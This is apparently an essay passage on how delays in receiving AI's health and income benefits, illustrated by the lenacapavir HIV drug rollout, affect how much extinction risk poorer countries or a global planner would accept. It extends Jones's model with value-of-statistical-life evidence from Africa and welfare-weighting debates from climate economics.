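Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, prevents nearly all HIV infections. Its American maker, Gilead Sciences, won approval in the United States in June 2025. Eswatini received its first doses five months later, as Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026), Eswatini and Zambia were the second and third countries in the world to offer it for prevention, which means they began using it before Europe did.

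A cheap version followed almost as quickly. American regulators approved the first generic 16 months after the original, according to a November 2026 report by Unitaid, a global health agency. The first delivery reached Zambia on 25 November. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that the generic is expected to cost $40 per person a year and eventually be sold in 120 countries.

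In May 2026 CHAI projected that more than 600,000 people in ten African countries would start on the drug that year, but by October 175,000 people in nine countries had received it, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). About 1.2 million people a year still catch HIV. South Africa had already approved the drug when the first shipments went to Africa in late 2025, but it received none until April 2026 and launched the drug in June. By 7 September, 55,123 people there had started on it, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Rwanda planned to begin in December with 12 health centres.

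Lenacapavir therefore took less than a year to arrive in poorer countries, but how long it will take to reach wide coverage there is still unknown. It is a favourable case, because Gilead, donors and several international agencies began planning the rollout before approval. Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before American regulators approved its own product.

### What causes the wait

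High prices held back HIV treatment in developing countries for years. A year of first-line treatment there cost $10,000 in 2000 and about $90 in 2007. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* describes how UN agencies, academics and major donors argued at the time for spending on prevention instead, and how patients' groups campaigned until prices and policies changed. Brazil's early start on treatment suggests that policy caused much of the delay.

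Patents can keep drug prices high, but Cockburn and colleagues found that they also bring drugs to market sooner. Entering a new country costs money for local approval, distribution and informing doctors, and a company is more willing to pay if nobody can immediately copy its product. Compared with having no drug patents, patents lasting 18 years or more cut the delay before launch by about 55%. Strict price controls lengthened the delay by about 25%, or by more than 80% when the researchers allowed for the possibility that governments choose price controls in response to the market. These estimates measure when drugs first went on sale, not whether people could afford them. Lenacapavir's licences are one way around the conflict between early launch and low prices, because the patent stays in force in rich countries while generic makers supply poorer ones.

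A lack of data on the disease delayed the Hib vaccine. As *Long Term Impact of Conjugate Vaccines on Haemophilus influenzae Meningitis* explains, the bacterium is hard to grow in a laboratory, and many patients had taken antibiotics before anyone took a sample. Governments therefore didn't know how much disease the vaccine would prevent. In 2006 the World Health Organization recommended it everywhere, which allowed countries to apply for help from Gavi, the international vaccine fund, without local data. Introductions rose sharply between 2007 and 2010. Gavi's funding also mattered, because most of these countries couldn't afford the vaccine.

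The remaining obstacles are mostly in supply and delivery. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) reports that Eswatini held back 10,000 doses for people due a second injection, so fewer new patients could start. In Mozambique, uptake fell because clinics ran short of the drug and the materials for the HIV test that people need first. Nine countries had to train more than 10,000 health workers. People also take lenacapavir tablets when they start the injections, and CHAI expects generic tablets to arrive after the generic injection. The campaign group Make Medicines Affordable warns that this delay could undermine the rollout. International HIV funding fell by 18% in 2025.

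AI could shorten some of these waits more than others. It could speed up the discovery of drugs for diseases that companies neglect, estimate a country's disease burden from poor records, prepare applications to dozens of regulators and forecast how many doses a clinic will need. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), the think tank Rethink Priorities expects AI to do well where the obstacle is missing knowledge, such as a shortage of specialists to read X-rays for tuberculosis, but thinks it unlikely to fully replace delivery systems, trained workers and supply chains. AI also would not change who pays. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden and receive less than 1% of research spending, and Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to follow the same markets unless governments or donors offer rewards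 for work on neglected diseases.

The health gains that need the least delivery capacity would probably arrive soonest. Clinics need few extra staff to give infants a vaccine at a visit they already make. MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine developed for Africa at less than 50 cents a dose, reached six of the 25 countries at risk within two years of its licence. Weather forecasts sent by text message need no clinic and can improve health by raising harvests. Lenacapavir replaces a daily pill with two visits a year, but people still need a reliable test and a trained person to give the injection. Treatments for cancer or heart disease that need scans, surgery or long follow-up would take longest.

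### The cutoff when health gains come late

A delay can go into the mortality version of Jones's model in the same way as it went into the income version. For the first D years, people die at the old rate and consumption grows at 2%. After that, the death rate falls to 0.5% and growth rises to 10%. The whole extinction risk still falls on the first day. At γ = 2, the gain is

G(D) = e^(−0.02 × D) × [116.7 + 16.3 × e^(−0.02 × D)]

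The 116.7 is the value of the extra years of life, 7 / 0.015 − 7 / 0.02. The 16.3 is the value of the extra consumption, 1 / 0.04 − 1 / 0.115. The cutoff is again G(D) / (325 + G(D)). The table also includes the cases where only one of the two gains comes late.

| Delay (D) | Only income gains late | Only health gains late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 10 years | 28.1% | 25.6% | 24.7% |
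| 20 years | 27.4% | 22.6% | 20.8% |
| 40 years | 26.6% | 17.5% | 14.6% |

A 20-year delay in medicines alone lowers the cutoff by 6.4 percentage points, four times as much as a 20-year delay in income gains. Getting medicines to a country sooner would therefore raise its cutoff much more than getting it faster growth sooner.

When the health and income gains both arrive late, a 20-year delay lowers the cutoff by about 28%, compared with more than half when AI raised only incomes. This is partly because extra years of life lose value only through discounting, at 2% a year, while extra income loses 4% a year. The gain is also now a large part of everything at stake. A 20-year delay shrinks G by 36%, but it also shrinks the total that the planner would be gambling with, so the cutoff falls by less than G does.

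The cutoff still falls by more percentage points, about eight compared with fewer than three, but it stays so high that the delay would rarely change a decision. A country that expected its death rate to halve 40 years from now would still accept a 10% risk of extinction, twice what a frontier economy would accept for income alone.

### Would the death rate halve?

That conclusion depends on the size of the health gain, which Jones chose as an illustration. Smaller reductions in mortality give much lower cutoffs:

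| Yearly death rate with AI | Cutoff with no delay | Cutoff after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| 0.75% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.9% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% (no change) | 4.9% | 2.3% |

In a rich country, halving mortality would take new treatments for cancer, heart disease and ageing. In many poorer countries, a large share of deaths come from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so delivering existing methods would do more than discovering new ones. HIV is the clearest example. Effective treatment has existed for 30 years, yet UNAIDS estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025. High treatment coverage isn't enough to bring death rates down to rich-country levels. In eastern and southern Africa, 85% of people with HIV are on treatment, slightly more than the 80% in western and central Europe and North America. But about 1.1% of people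 with HIV in the African region died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, compared with 0.4% in the richer region. In western and central Africa, where coverage is 74%, the figure was 2.1%. Late diagnosis and interrupted treatment probably explain much of the difference, and a better drug would only partly solve those problems.

More encouragingly, the same figures show that AIDS-related deaths have fallen by 57% since 2010, mainly through wider use of existing drugs. A poorer country could greatly cut its death rate with today's medicine if it had the money and the clinics. Such a country may also have more to gain than Jones's figures imply. If its death rate were 1.6% a year, equivalent to a life expectancy of about 62, halving it would justify a risk of 35% with no delay and 24% with a 20-year delay. But if the reduction has to wait for AI-driven growth to pay for clinics and staff, health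 gains will come no sooner than income gains.

Some of this progress would happen without AI, but Jones holds the death rate without AI at 1% forever. If ordinary progress would halve that rate in 50 years anyway, and AI only brings the date forward, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 20% for a country that gets AI's benefits at once and 10.5% for one that waits 20 years. The delay now removes nearly half of the cutoff, because each year of waiting reduces the time by which AI is ahead of ordinary progress. This assumption is probably more realistic for a country whose people die mainly of treatable diseases.

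## Whether poorer countries would accept more risk

The calculations so far assumed that the waiting country had the American level of consumption, but the countries likely to wait longest are much poorer. An extra dollar does more for someone who has little, so a poor country might reasonably accept more risk for faster growth. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a delay should make poorer countries more cautious.

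In a short section on how the value of life varies between people, Jones says that people in the poorest countries, and low-income Americans, would be "more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards, while rich or very risk-averse people would be less willing. Nick Bostrom reaches a related conclusion, that the poor should prefer earlier deployment. Jones gives no cutoffs for poorer countries, but they can be calculated from his formula.

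### The objection in numbers

Suppose that everyone in the world has the same utility function, with γ = 2 and ū = 7, and that a country's consumption per person is c times the American level. Its growth rates and discount rate are the same as America's. The part of welfare that depends on consumption is then 1/c times as large, which gives

U₀ = 350 − 25 / c and G(0) = 16.7 / c

At half of American consumption, the gain from AI doubles from 16.7 to 33.3, and the welfare at stake falls from 325 to 300. The cutoff for acceptable risk is the gain divided by the sum of the two, 33.3 / 333.3, or 10%, about twice the frontier's. At a quarter of American consumption, the cutoff is 21%.

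A delay shrinks these gains at the same 4% a year as before, so there is some delay at which the poorer country's cutoff falls to the frontier's 4.9%. This is the break-even lag. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the gain to the welfare at stake, G / U₀, which is 5.1% for a frontier economy with no delay. For the country at half of American consumption, the ratio starts at 11.1%, which is 2.17 times as high. The break-even lag is the time it takes for the gain to shrink by that factor, ln(2.17) / 0.04, or about 19 years. For any level of consumption, the formula simplifies to

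break-even lag = 25 × ln[13 / (14c − 1)]

| Consumption (US = 1) | Value of a life-year (v) | Cutoff with no delay | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% | None |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 10% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 19 years |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% | 11% | 5.1% | 41 years |

By this calculation, poverty often raises the risk a country would accept by more than delay lowers it. The delay is plausibly about 5 to 25 years. The country with half of American consumption would accept less risk than the frontier only if its delay were near the top of that range, and the country with a quarter would accept more risk than the frontier at any delay in the range.

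The advantage is smaller if AI also improves health. If AI also halves the death rate, and both kinds of gain arrive late, the break-even lags drop to about 8 and 22 years. The health gains add the same number of years of life in every country, and this utility function assigns a lower value to a year in a poor country, so the value of those gains doesn't grow as income falls.

### Where one utility function breaks down

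The same formula gives absurd results for most of the countries the objection is about. Welfare in a given year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a share of American consumption. This is zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures, and the formula implies that a year lived on less is worse than being dead. Average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China is about $4,200. At a fourteenth of American consumption, even a whole future of 2% growth is worth nothing, so the planner would accept any risk of extinction.

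The trouble starts well above that level. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that there are reasons why a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption, because a person would give up all their consumption to stay alive and have it. In the table, the country at a quarter of American consumption has a v of 0.75, so its 21% cutoff and 41-year break-even lag rest on a value this argument rules out. The lowest consumption at which v reaches 1 is two sevenths of the American level.

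These results follow from how quickly the formula lowers the value of life as income falls. Economists measure that value as the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a group of people would pay, between them, to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $600 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, their VSL is $6 million. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. In Jones's model, treating income and consumption as moving together, it is

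elasticity = γ + 1/v

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the income elasticity of the VSL is about 2.2 at the American income level, and it rises as income falls. If the elasticity were 1, the VSL would be the same multiple of income everywhere, so v would be 6 in Malawi as well as in America, and poorer countries would have no special reason to accept more risk. The size of the objection therefore depends on this elasticity, which economists have tried to measure.

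### Estimates of the elasticity

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collects 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. It finds that the income elasticity of the VSL is between 0.5 and 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries. Assuming an elasticity of 1, it estimates the average VSL at $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones.

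Only 190 of those estimates came from outside the United States, from 13 countries. The poorest were India and Pakistan, and none was a low-income country. Viscusi and Masterman also think that researchers elsewhere tend to publish results close to the well-known American ones. The average VSL in the foreign studies was $15.6 million, higher than the American average of $13 million, although the foreign workers earned less. Such a bias would make the elasticity look too low. They corrected for it statistically but may not have removed it all.

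Some studies of countries that got richer have found higher elasticities. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) cites a study of Taiwan from 1982 to 1997 that found an elasticity between 2 and 3, and one of the United States from 1940 to 1980 that found 1.5 to 1.7. Another American study found 2.2 for low-paid workers and 1.2 for high-paid ones. These results are close to Jones's formula and support the objection, though attitudes to danger may have changed in both countries for reasons other than income. Even the low-paid Americans earned about $20,000 a year, far more than most people in poor countries.

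Hammitt and Robinson then tested what each elasticity would mean for sub-Saharan Africa, where average income was about $1,900, starting from an American VSL of $6.3 million:

| Elasticity | VSL at an income of $1,900 | VSL in years of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.3 million | 680 |
| 1.0 | $260,000 | 137 |
| 1.5 | $52,900 | 28 |
| 2.0 | $10,700 | 6 |

An elasticity of 0.5 implies that people would pay 7% of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is hard to believe of someone who struggles to buy food. An elasticity of 2 implies that a life is worth only six years of income, which is less than a young adult can expect to consume over the coming decades. Hammitt and Robinson therefore recommend a floor, so that no estimate of the VSL falls below a person's expected future income or consumption. That floor rules out most of what Jones's formula implies for very poor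 countries.

*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe, 2019) reports that recent reviews mostly recommend an elasticity between 1.0 and 1.2 for lower-income countries. Robinson and her colleagues found only 26 studies done in the 172 countries that counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, so these recommendations depend heavily on evidence from richer countries.

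### Evidence from Africa

A few researchers have measured the value of life in Africa directly, by watching the choices people make or by asking them.

Travellers between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and its international airport had to cross a wide estuary. The ferry cost $2 and killed about 4.4 passengers per 100,000 trips. A water taxi cost $40, took about an hour less and killed about 2.6. The other options were a hovercraft and a helicopter, which was the fastest and by far the most dangerous. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, surveyed 561 travellers in 2012 and used their choices to estimate how much they would pay for safety, after allowing for comfort and the value of their time. The average value of a statistical life was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for non-African travellers.

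Each group's VSL was about nine times its average yearly earnings, as an elasticity of 1 would predict. But the African travellers were an elite who earned more than the median American household, so the comparison is weak evidence about poor people. When León and Miguel compared individuals within the sample, they found an elasticity of only 0.03 to 0.04. Their 2013 draft, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, reported 1.77 alongside the same two averages. The data are clearly not enough to determine the elasticity. A VSL of nine years' earnings is also implausibly low for people who expected to live another 40 years, and the travellers may not have thought hard about risks of a few in 100,000.

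Fatalism may matter as well as income. The African travellers were more likely to believe that fate decides what happens to them, and more fatalistic travellers paid less for safety. Differences in earnings, fatalism and expected lifespan together accounted for about a third of the gap between the two groups.

The lowest value comes from *Spring Cleaning*, a study by Kremer, Leino and colleagues of an organisation in rural Kenya that sealed natural springs in concrete to keep the water clean. The springs were protected in random order. Diarrhoea among young children fell by about a quarter, and some families walked further to reach a protected spring. The extra walking was worth $2.96 per household a year, which implies that parents would pay at most $769 to prevent one child's death, less than two years of Kenya's GDP per person. Kremer and colleagues conclude that demand for health rises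 steeply with income, and note that a model with a curvature of 2, like the one behind the objection, would put the VSL in Kenya between about $950 and $2,700.

The $769 is a weak measure of what a life is worth to these parents. A typical child went from roughly five bouts of diarrhoea a year to four, which is hard for a parent to notice, let alone connect to a small change in the chance of death. The figure also depends on valuing a day of walking at 9 cents, about 7% of a farm labourer's wage. If time is valued at a quarter of the wage, the figure rises to $2,715. The choices also concerned children's health, which parents may value differently from their own.

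The best evidence on how poor adults value their own lives comes from a survey by the research organisation IDinsight, reported in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024). In 2019, interviewers spoke to 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya, whose consumption averaged about $750 a year after adjusting for local prices. The interviewers first explained probability with pictures and simple examples, then asked how much people would pay, in instalments over ten years, to cut their risk of dying in that time by 5 in 1,000. The average answer was $393, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $79,000.

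An elasticity of 1.5 would have predicted about $14,000. Respondents valued a year of life at 3.9 to 5.3 times their annual consumption, depending on the method, which is not far below the 6 that Jones uses for Americans. Since the average American consumes about 50 times as much, the elasticity between the two groups is only about 1.0 to 1.1. Redfern and colleagues report similar values, between 3.5 and 6 times GDP per person, from studies in Burkina Faso and Tanzania.

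These answers were hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. In the Kenyan springs study, households said they would pay an average of $17.64 a year for a protected spring, six times what their walking implied. More than a third of IDinsight's respondents failed at least one check of whether they understood small risks. People first offered a 10-in-1,000 reduction in risk said they would pay only about 50% more than those first offered 5 in 1,000, although the reduction was twice as large. So the true value could be well below 3.9, but it can't reasonably be below 1.

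### Break-even lags with measured values

A country's own value of a life-year, v, can replace the one that Jones's formula assigns. The calculation keeps γ = 2 for the country's gains from growth and measures consumption relative to the country's own level today. The gain from AI is then 16.7 for every country, and the welfare at stake is 50v + 25.

| Value of a life-year (v) | Where the value comes from | Cutoff with no delay | After 20 years | Break-even lag |
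|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Elasticity of 1 | 4.9% | 2.3% | None |
| 5.3 | Ghana and Kenya survey, high estimate | 5.4% | 2.5% | 3 years |
| 3.9 | Ghana and Kenya survey, low estimate | 7.0% | 3.3% | 10 years |
| 3 | Elasticity of 1.5, at a quarter of US consumption | 8.7% | 4.1% | 15 years |
| 1 | Lowest value that makes sense | 18% | 9.1% | 37 years |

If v is 6 everywhere, any delay puts a poorer country's cutoff below the frontier's. With the survey's values, a delay of 3 to 10 years is enough, and most of the plausible range for D is longer than that. With an elasticity of 1.5, the break-even delay is 15 years for a country at a quarter of American consumption and 25 years for one at a tenth. Even at the lowest sensible value of life, a country that waited 40 or 50 years would accept less risk than the frontier.

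The change arises because AI raises growth rates, which multiply what people already have. A dollar is worth more to a poor person, but a tenfold rise in income gives an extra $6,750 to someone living on $750 and an extra $360,000 to someone living on $40,000. Whether the poor person values that rise more, relative to their own life, depends on how the value of life changes with income, and the survey suggests that it falls almost in proportion to income.

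One weakness of the table is that it combines an elasticity near 1 with a curvature (γ) of 2. That is impossible if the whole world shares one utility function, because the elasticity would then be γ + 1/v. The calculation therefore assumes that countries differ in something besides income, so that a person in Kenya finds life about as worthwhile, relative to what they consume, as an American does. That could be true if people judge their consumption by what is normal around them, or if family and friendship account for much of what makes life good. But it also has the awkward implication that if Kenya became as rich as America is now, its v would be higher than America's is now.

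The alternative is to keep one utility function and conclude that its curvature is close to 1. With logarithmic utility, the elasticity is about 1.2 at the American level, within the range of the recent recommendations. The cutoffs with no delay are 36% for a frontier economy, 39% at half of American consumption and 42% at a quarter. Every country would accept very large risks, and poorer ones would accept only slightly more. The break-even lags for the two poorer economies are about 5 and 11 years. Both ways of fitting an elasticity near 1 make the objection much weaker, although the second also makes delay matter less to whether anyone should go ahead.

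All these studies also concern small risks to one person. A planner who uses them to judge a 5% chance that everyone dies has to assume that people would want compensation at the same rate for a risk at least five times larger, and that they would feel the same about their whole community dying as about dying alone. IDinsight came closer to testing the second assumption by asking respondents to act as decision-makers for their community and choose between a programme that saved more children's lives and one that saved fewer but gave cash to many households. Among those who understood the task, the average respondent valued one child's life as much as giving $1,000 to each of 91 households. But 38% never chose the cash, even when it would go to as many as 10,000 households. In Ghana, 52% never chose it.

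Some of these people doubted that the money would reach anyone or that the recipients would use it well, so their refusal doesn't prove that they put no price on a life. But IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that pilot surveys in Kenya and India in 2025 again found many people who put saving lives above large sums of cash, often because they saw it as a moral duty. The Kenyan results were close to those of 2019, even after IDinsight tried several ways to get more careful answers. People who reason like this might reject a gamble on extinction that a planner using their personal VSL would accept for them.

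### Optimism about AI

International opinion polls usually find more optimism about AI in emerging economies than in rich ones, but this is not direct evidence that poorer countries would accept more risk. Pollsters typically ask whether people trust AI, whether it will improve people's jobs, or whether it will do more good than harm. An optimistic answer could mean that a person expects large gains, expects them soon, or thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Only the first two would raise the cutoff, δ*. The third is a belief about the actual risk, δ, and someone who holds it could still refuse a gamble if they came to believe the risk was 5%.

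If people expect gains to arrive sooner than they will, their optimism would also lead them to accept too much risk. Someone in Nairobi who already uses a chatbot may reasonably feel that AI has arrived, even if the income growth that would justify the risk is 20 years away. Many international polls also take place online, so in poorer countries they reach mostly urban, educated people, who are likely to benefit first.

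A poll that measured tolerance of extinction risk would have to state the risk, the size of the gain and when it would arrive, and vary each. IDinsight's experience suggests that this would be difficult but possible. Its respondents, more than half of whom couldn't read and write, could compare risks of 5 and 10 in 1,000 after training, but had trouble telling 10 in 1,000 from 10 in 10,000. That difference matters most here, because a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff for acceptable risk.

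## How a global planner combines countries with different delays

Suppose advanced AI carries a 4% risk of killing everyone. By the calculations above, a frontier economy should accept that risk, because its cutoff is 4.9%. A country that waits 20 years for the gains, and values a year of life as highly relative to its own consumption, should refuse it, because its cutoff is 2.3%. The risk falls on both countries, so they cannot both get the outcome they should choose.

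In practice, the countries that build frontier AI will probably decide how much risk the world accepts. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the gap between these countries and those that mostly use frontier AI leaves cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. To judge such a decision, economists often imagine a global planner who weighs the welfare of everyone in the world. The planner's answer depends on how long AI's benefits take to reach each country and on welfare weights, which determine how much a gain to one person counts against a gain to another.

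### The planner's cutoff

The number of people cancels out of Jones's calculation because everyone in it has the same consumption and the same growth. With several countries, population matters, since a delay that affects a billion people should count for more than one that affects a million. For each country, the planner multiplies welfare per person (U) by the country's share of the world's people (n) and by its welfare weight (w), and then adds up the results. Everyone faces the same risk, so the cutoff is

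δ* = 1 − Σ w n U(without AI) / Σ w n U(with AI)

where Σ means the sum over all countries.

A longer lag in any country lowers this cutoff. Let A be the weighted sum of welfare without AI, and B the weighted sum of the countries' gains from AI. Then

δ* = B / (A + B)

Lengthening one country's lag shrinks its gain, which lowers B, leaves A unchanged, and so lowers δ*. This holds for any number of countries and any positive weights.

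The ratio B / A is an average of the countries' own ratios of gain to welfare at stake, so the planner's cutoff always lies between the lowest and highest national cutoffs. Changing the weights only moves it within that range.

### Two blocs

To see how much a lag matters, suppose 20% of the world's people live in a frontier bloc, consume at the American level and get AI's gains at once. The other 80% consume a quarter as much per person and get the gains D years later. The curvature of utility is 2, and the other inputs come from Jones.

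If everyone has the same utility function, welfare without AI is 325 per person in the frontier bloc and 250 in the poorer one, so A is 0.2 × 325 + 0.8 × 250 = 265. The gains are 16.7 per person in the frontier bloc and 66.7 in the poorer one, before any delay, so

B = 3.3 + 53.3 × e^(−0.04 × D)

With a 20-year lag, B is 27.3 and the cutoff is 27.3 / 292.3, or 9.3%.

The planner can instead give a life-year the same value (v) everywhere, equal to six years of a person's own consumption, and count each life equally. Welfare without AI is then 325 per person in both blocs, and the gain before any delay is 16.7. A is 325, and the 53.3 in the formula for B becomes 13.3. With a 20-year lag, the cutoff is 9.3 / 334.3, or 2.8%.

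| Lag of the poorer bloc | Poorer bloc's own cutoff, one utility function | Planner's cutoff, one utility function | Poorer bloc's own cutoff, same v | Planner's cutoff, same v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 15% | 12.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 20 years | 11% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 40 years | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Gains never arrive | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.0% |

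The frontier bloc's own cutoff is 4.9% in every case. With one utility function, the planner would accept more risk than that at any lag up to 41 years, the poorer bloc's break-even lag. With the same v everywhere, the planner would accept less risk than the frontier bloc at any lag. The planner's cutoff crosses 4.9% at the poorer bloc's break-even lag because both blocs have the same cutoff there, so any average of the two is also 4.9%. If v were 3.9, the lower estimate from the survey in Ghana and Kenya, the crossing would come at about ten years, near the middle of the plausible range of delays.

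The figures for one utility function are less credible because they put v in the poorer bloc below 1. Under that function, a year of life also brings only 3 units of welfare at a quarter of American consumption, against 6 at the American level, so a planner who weights every unit of welfare equally counts a death in the poorer bloc as a smaller loss.

In the bottom row, 80% of people share the danger but never benefit, so with the same v the planner's cutoff is about a fifth of the frontier's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of two players racing to build artificial general intelligence. A leader who counts only its own possible ruin, and not the other player's, deploys too early even if it estimates the risk correctly. When the winner takes everything, the planner gives ruin exactly twice the weight that the leader does. In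 the formula above, two equally large countries, one of which never benefits, would have a joint cutoff of 2.5%, about half of the frontier's.

Faster population growth in the poorer bloc can lower the planner's cutoff further, because it lowers that bloc's effective discount rate. If the bloc's population grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster, as in the earlier example, the cutoff at a 20-year lag and the same v drops from 2.8% to 1.5%. This again assumes that the faster growth never ends.

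### Choosing the weights

Utilitarians usually add up everyone's welfare with equal weights. Other weights give very different answers. The table shows four ways of combining the two blocs under each of the two assumptions about the value of life.

| Rule | Value of a life-year | No lag | 20 years | 40 years | Gains never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | One utility function | 17.6% | 9.3% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
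| Weights by spending power (Negishi) | One utility function | 7.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Double weight on the poorer bloc | One utility function | 19.1% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| No country worse off | One utility function | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Equal weights | Same v | 4.9% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Weights by spending power (Negishi) | Same v | 4.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Double weight on the poorer bloc | Same v | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
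| No country worse off | Same v | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0% |

If the gains never reach the poorer bloc, the cutoff ranges from zero to 4.1%, depending on the weights. With a 20-year lag and the same v, it ranges from 2.3% to 3.6%.

### Weighting by spending power

Negishi weights are common in the models that economists use to set carbon prices. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much an extra dollar benefits them. An extra dollar benefits the rich less, but their higher weights offset this, so a planner using these weights counts a dollar the same whoever receives it.

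In the two-bloc example with one utility function, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to a person in the poorer bloc, so the planner gives that person a weight of 1/16. The richer 20% of people each consume four times as much as the poorer 80%, so the two blocs spend the same amount in total and, without a lag, contribute equally to the planner's gain. But the poorer bloc has 80% of the people who would die and only 16% of the weighted welfare that a catastrophe would destroy. This is why even an endless delay lowers the cutoff only from 7.9% to 4.1%.

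Lang (2025) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* why climate modellers adopted Negishi weights. Negishi proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum of welfare gives the same result as competitive markets, which makes the market outcome easier to compute. A planner with equal weights would move huge sums from rich to poor regions, which modellers thought politically unrealistic. Negishi weights remove the reason for such transfers and yield a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. On this view, the weights describe how markets behave and carry no moral judgement. William Nordhaus, whose RICE model uses them, has written that the result has no compelling ethical force if the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable.

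A planner deciding whether to risk everyone's life can't rely on that defence, because the question is what ought to happen. The usual moral argument for counting dollars equally is the Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, show that adding up costs and benefits this way amounts to using Negishi weights. Supporters of the test say that governments should maximize the total and then redistribute it through taxes, or that the same people won't lose every time.

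Neither argument fits AI well. No world government can tax the frontier's gains, and no later policy can offset the losses from a catastrophe that kills everyone. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) cites an objection from the economist Amartya Sen that applies even where redistribution is possible. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone is better off and the test is unnecessary, but if they don't, the test justifies harming some people for the benefit of others.

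Bressler and Heal describe a better argument for letting values differ with income, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A government that makes people pay $70 to remove a small risk overrides their judgement about their own lives if they would choose to pay no more than $50. By the same reasoning, a planner who imposed the frontier's caution on people who wanted faster growth would not be helping them. But Sunstein's argument works only when the people who bear the burden also get the benefit. It fails when one group's factory pollutes another group's air. A late country is in much the same position as the second group, because it faces the full danger while others get the early gains.

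With Negishi weights and one utility function, the planner in the example would also treat one death in the frontier bloc as equal to 21 deaths in the poorer one. With the same v everywhere, the ratio is four to one. In 1995, a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, valued deaths in developed countries ten times as highly as deaths in developing ones. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and governments did not accept it. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that some current methods still count one death in Ireland as much as 76 in Niger. American and British agencies use a single average value for every life within their own borders.

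Two further criticisms come from climate economics. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, argues that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between world regions. Lang adds that they are inconsistent, since the models assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer generation but not to a richer country. The AI calculation has the same problem. Its cutoffs are low because extra consumption does little for people who are already rich. A Negishi planner accepts this when comparing a person's present with their future but ignores it when comparing America with Malawi.

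Climate economists have measured how much the choice of weights matters. Lang found that equal weights raise the best worldwide carbon price by about 15%. If richer countries can pay a higher price than poorer ones, equal weights instead cut total emissions by 21%. Other comparisons find much larger effects. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Their estimate rose nearly eightfold when they applied income weights that the US government had allowed its agencies to use from 2023. Even so, fewer than 5% of the studies published between 2020 and 2025 used such weights, down from almost 40% in the early 2000s, according to Zito Guerriero and colleagues.

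Lang also proved that equal weights give a higher uniform carbon price than Negishi weights only if poorer countries prefer a higher price. In the RICE model, Africa prefers a price more than twice as high as the United States does. Similarly, moving from Negishi to equal weights lowers the planner's cutoff for AI risk only if the poorer bloc's own cutoff is below the frontier's. At a 20-year lag, the move lowers the cutoff from 3.6% to 2.8% if v is the same everywhere, but raises it from 5.9% to 9.3% if everyone has the same utility function. A planner who cares more about the poor may therefore be more or less cautious about AI, depending on what a life-year is worth to people in poorer countries.

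### Priority to the worse off

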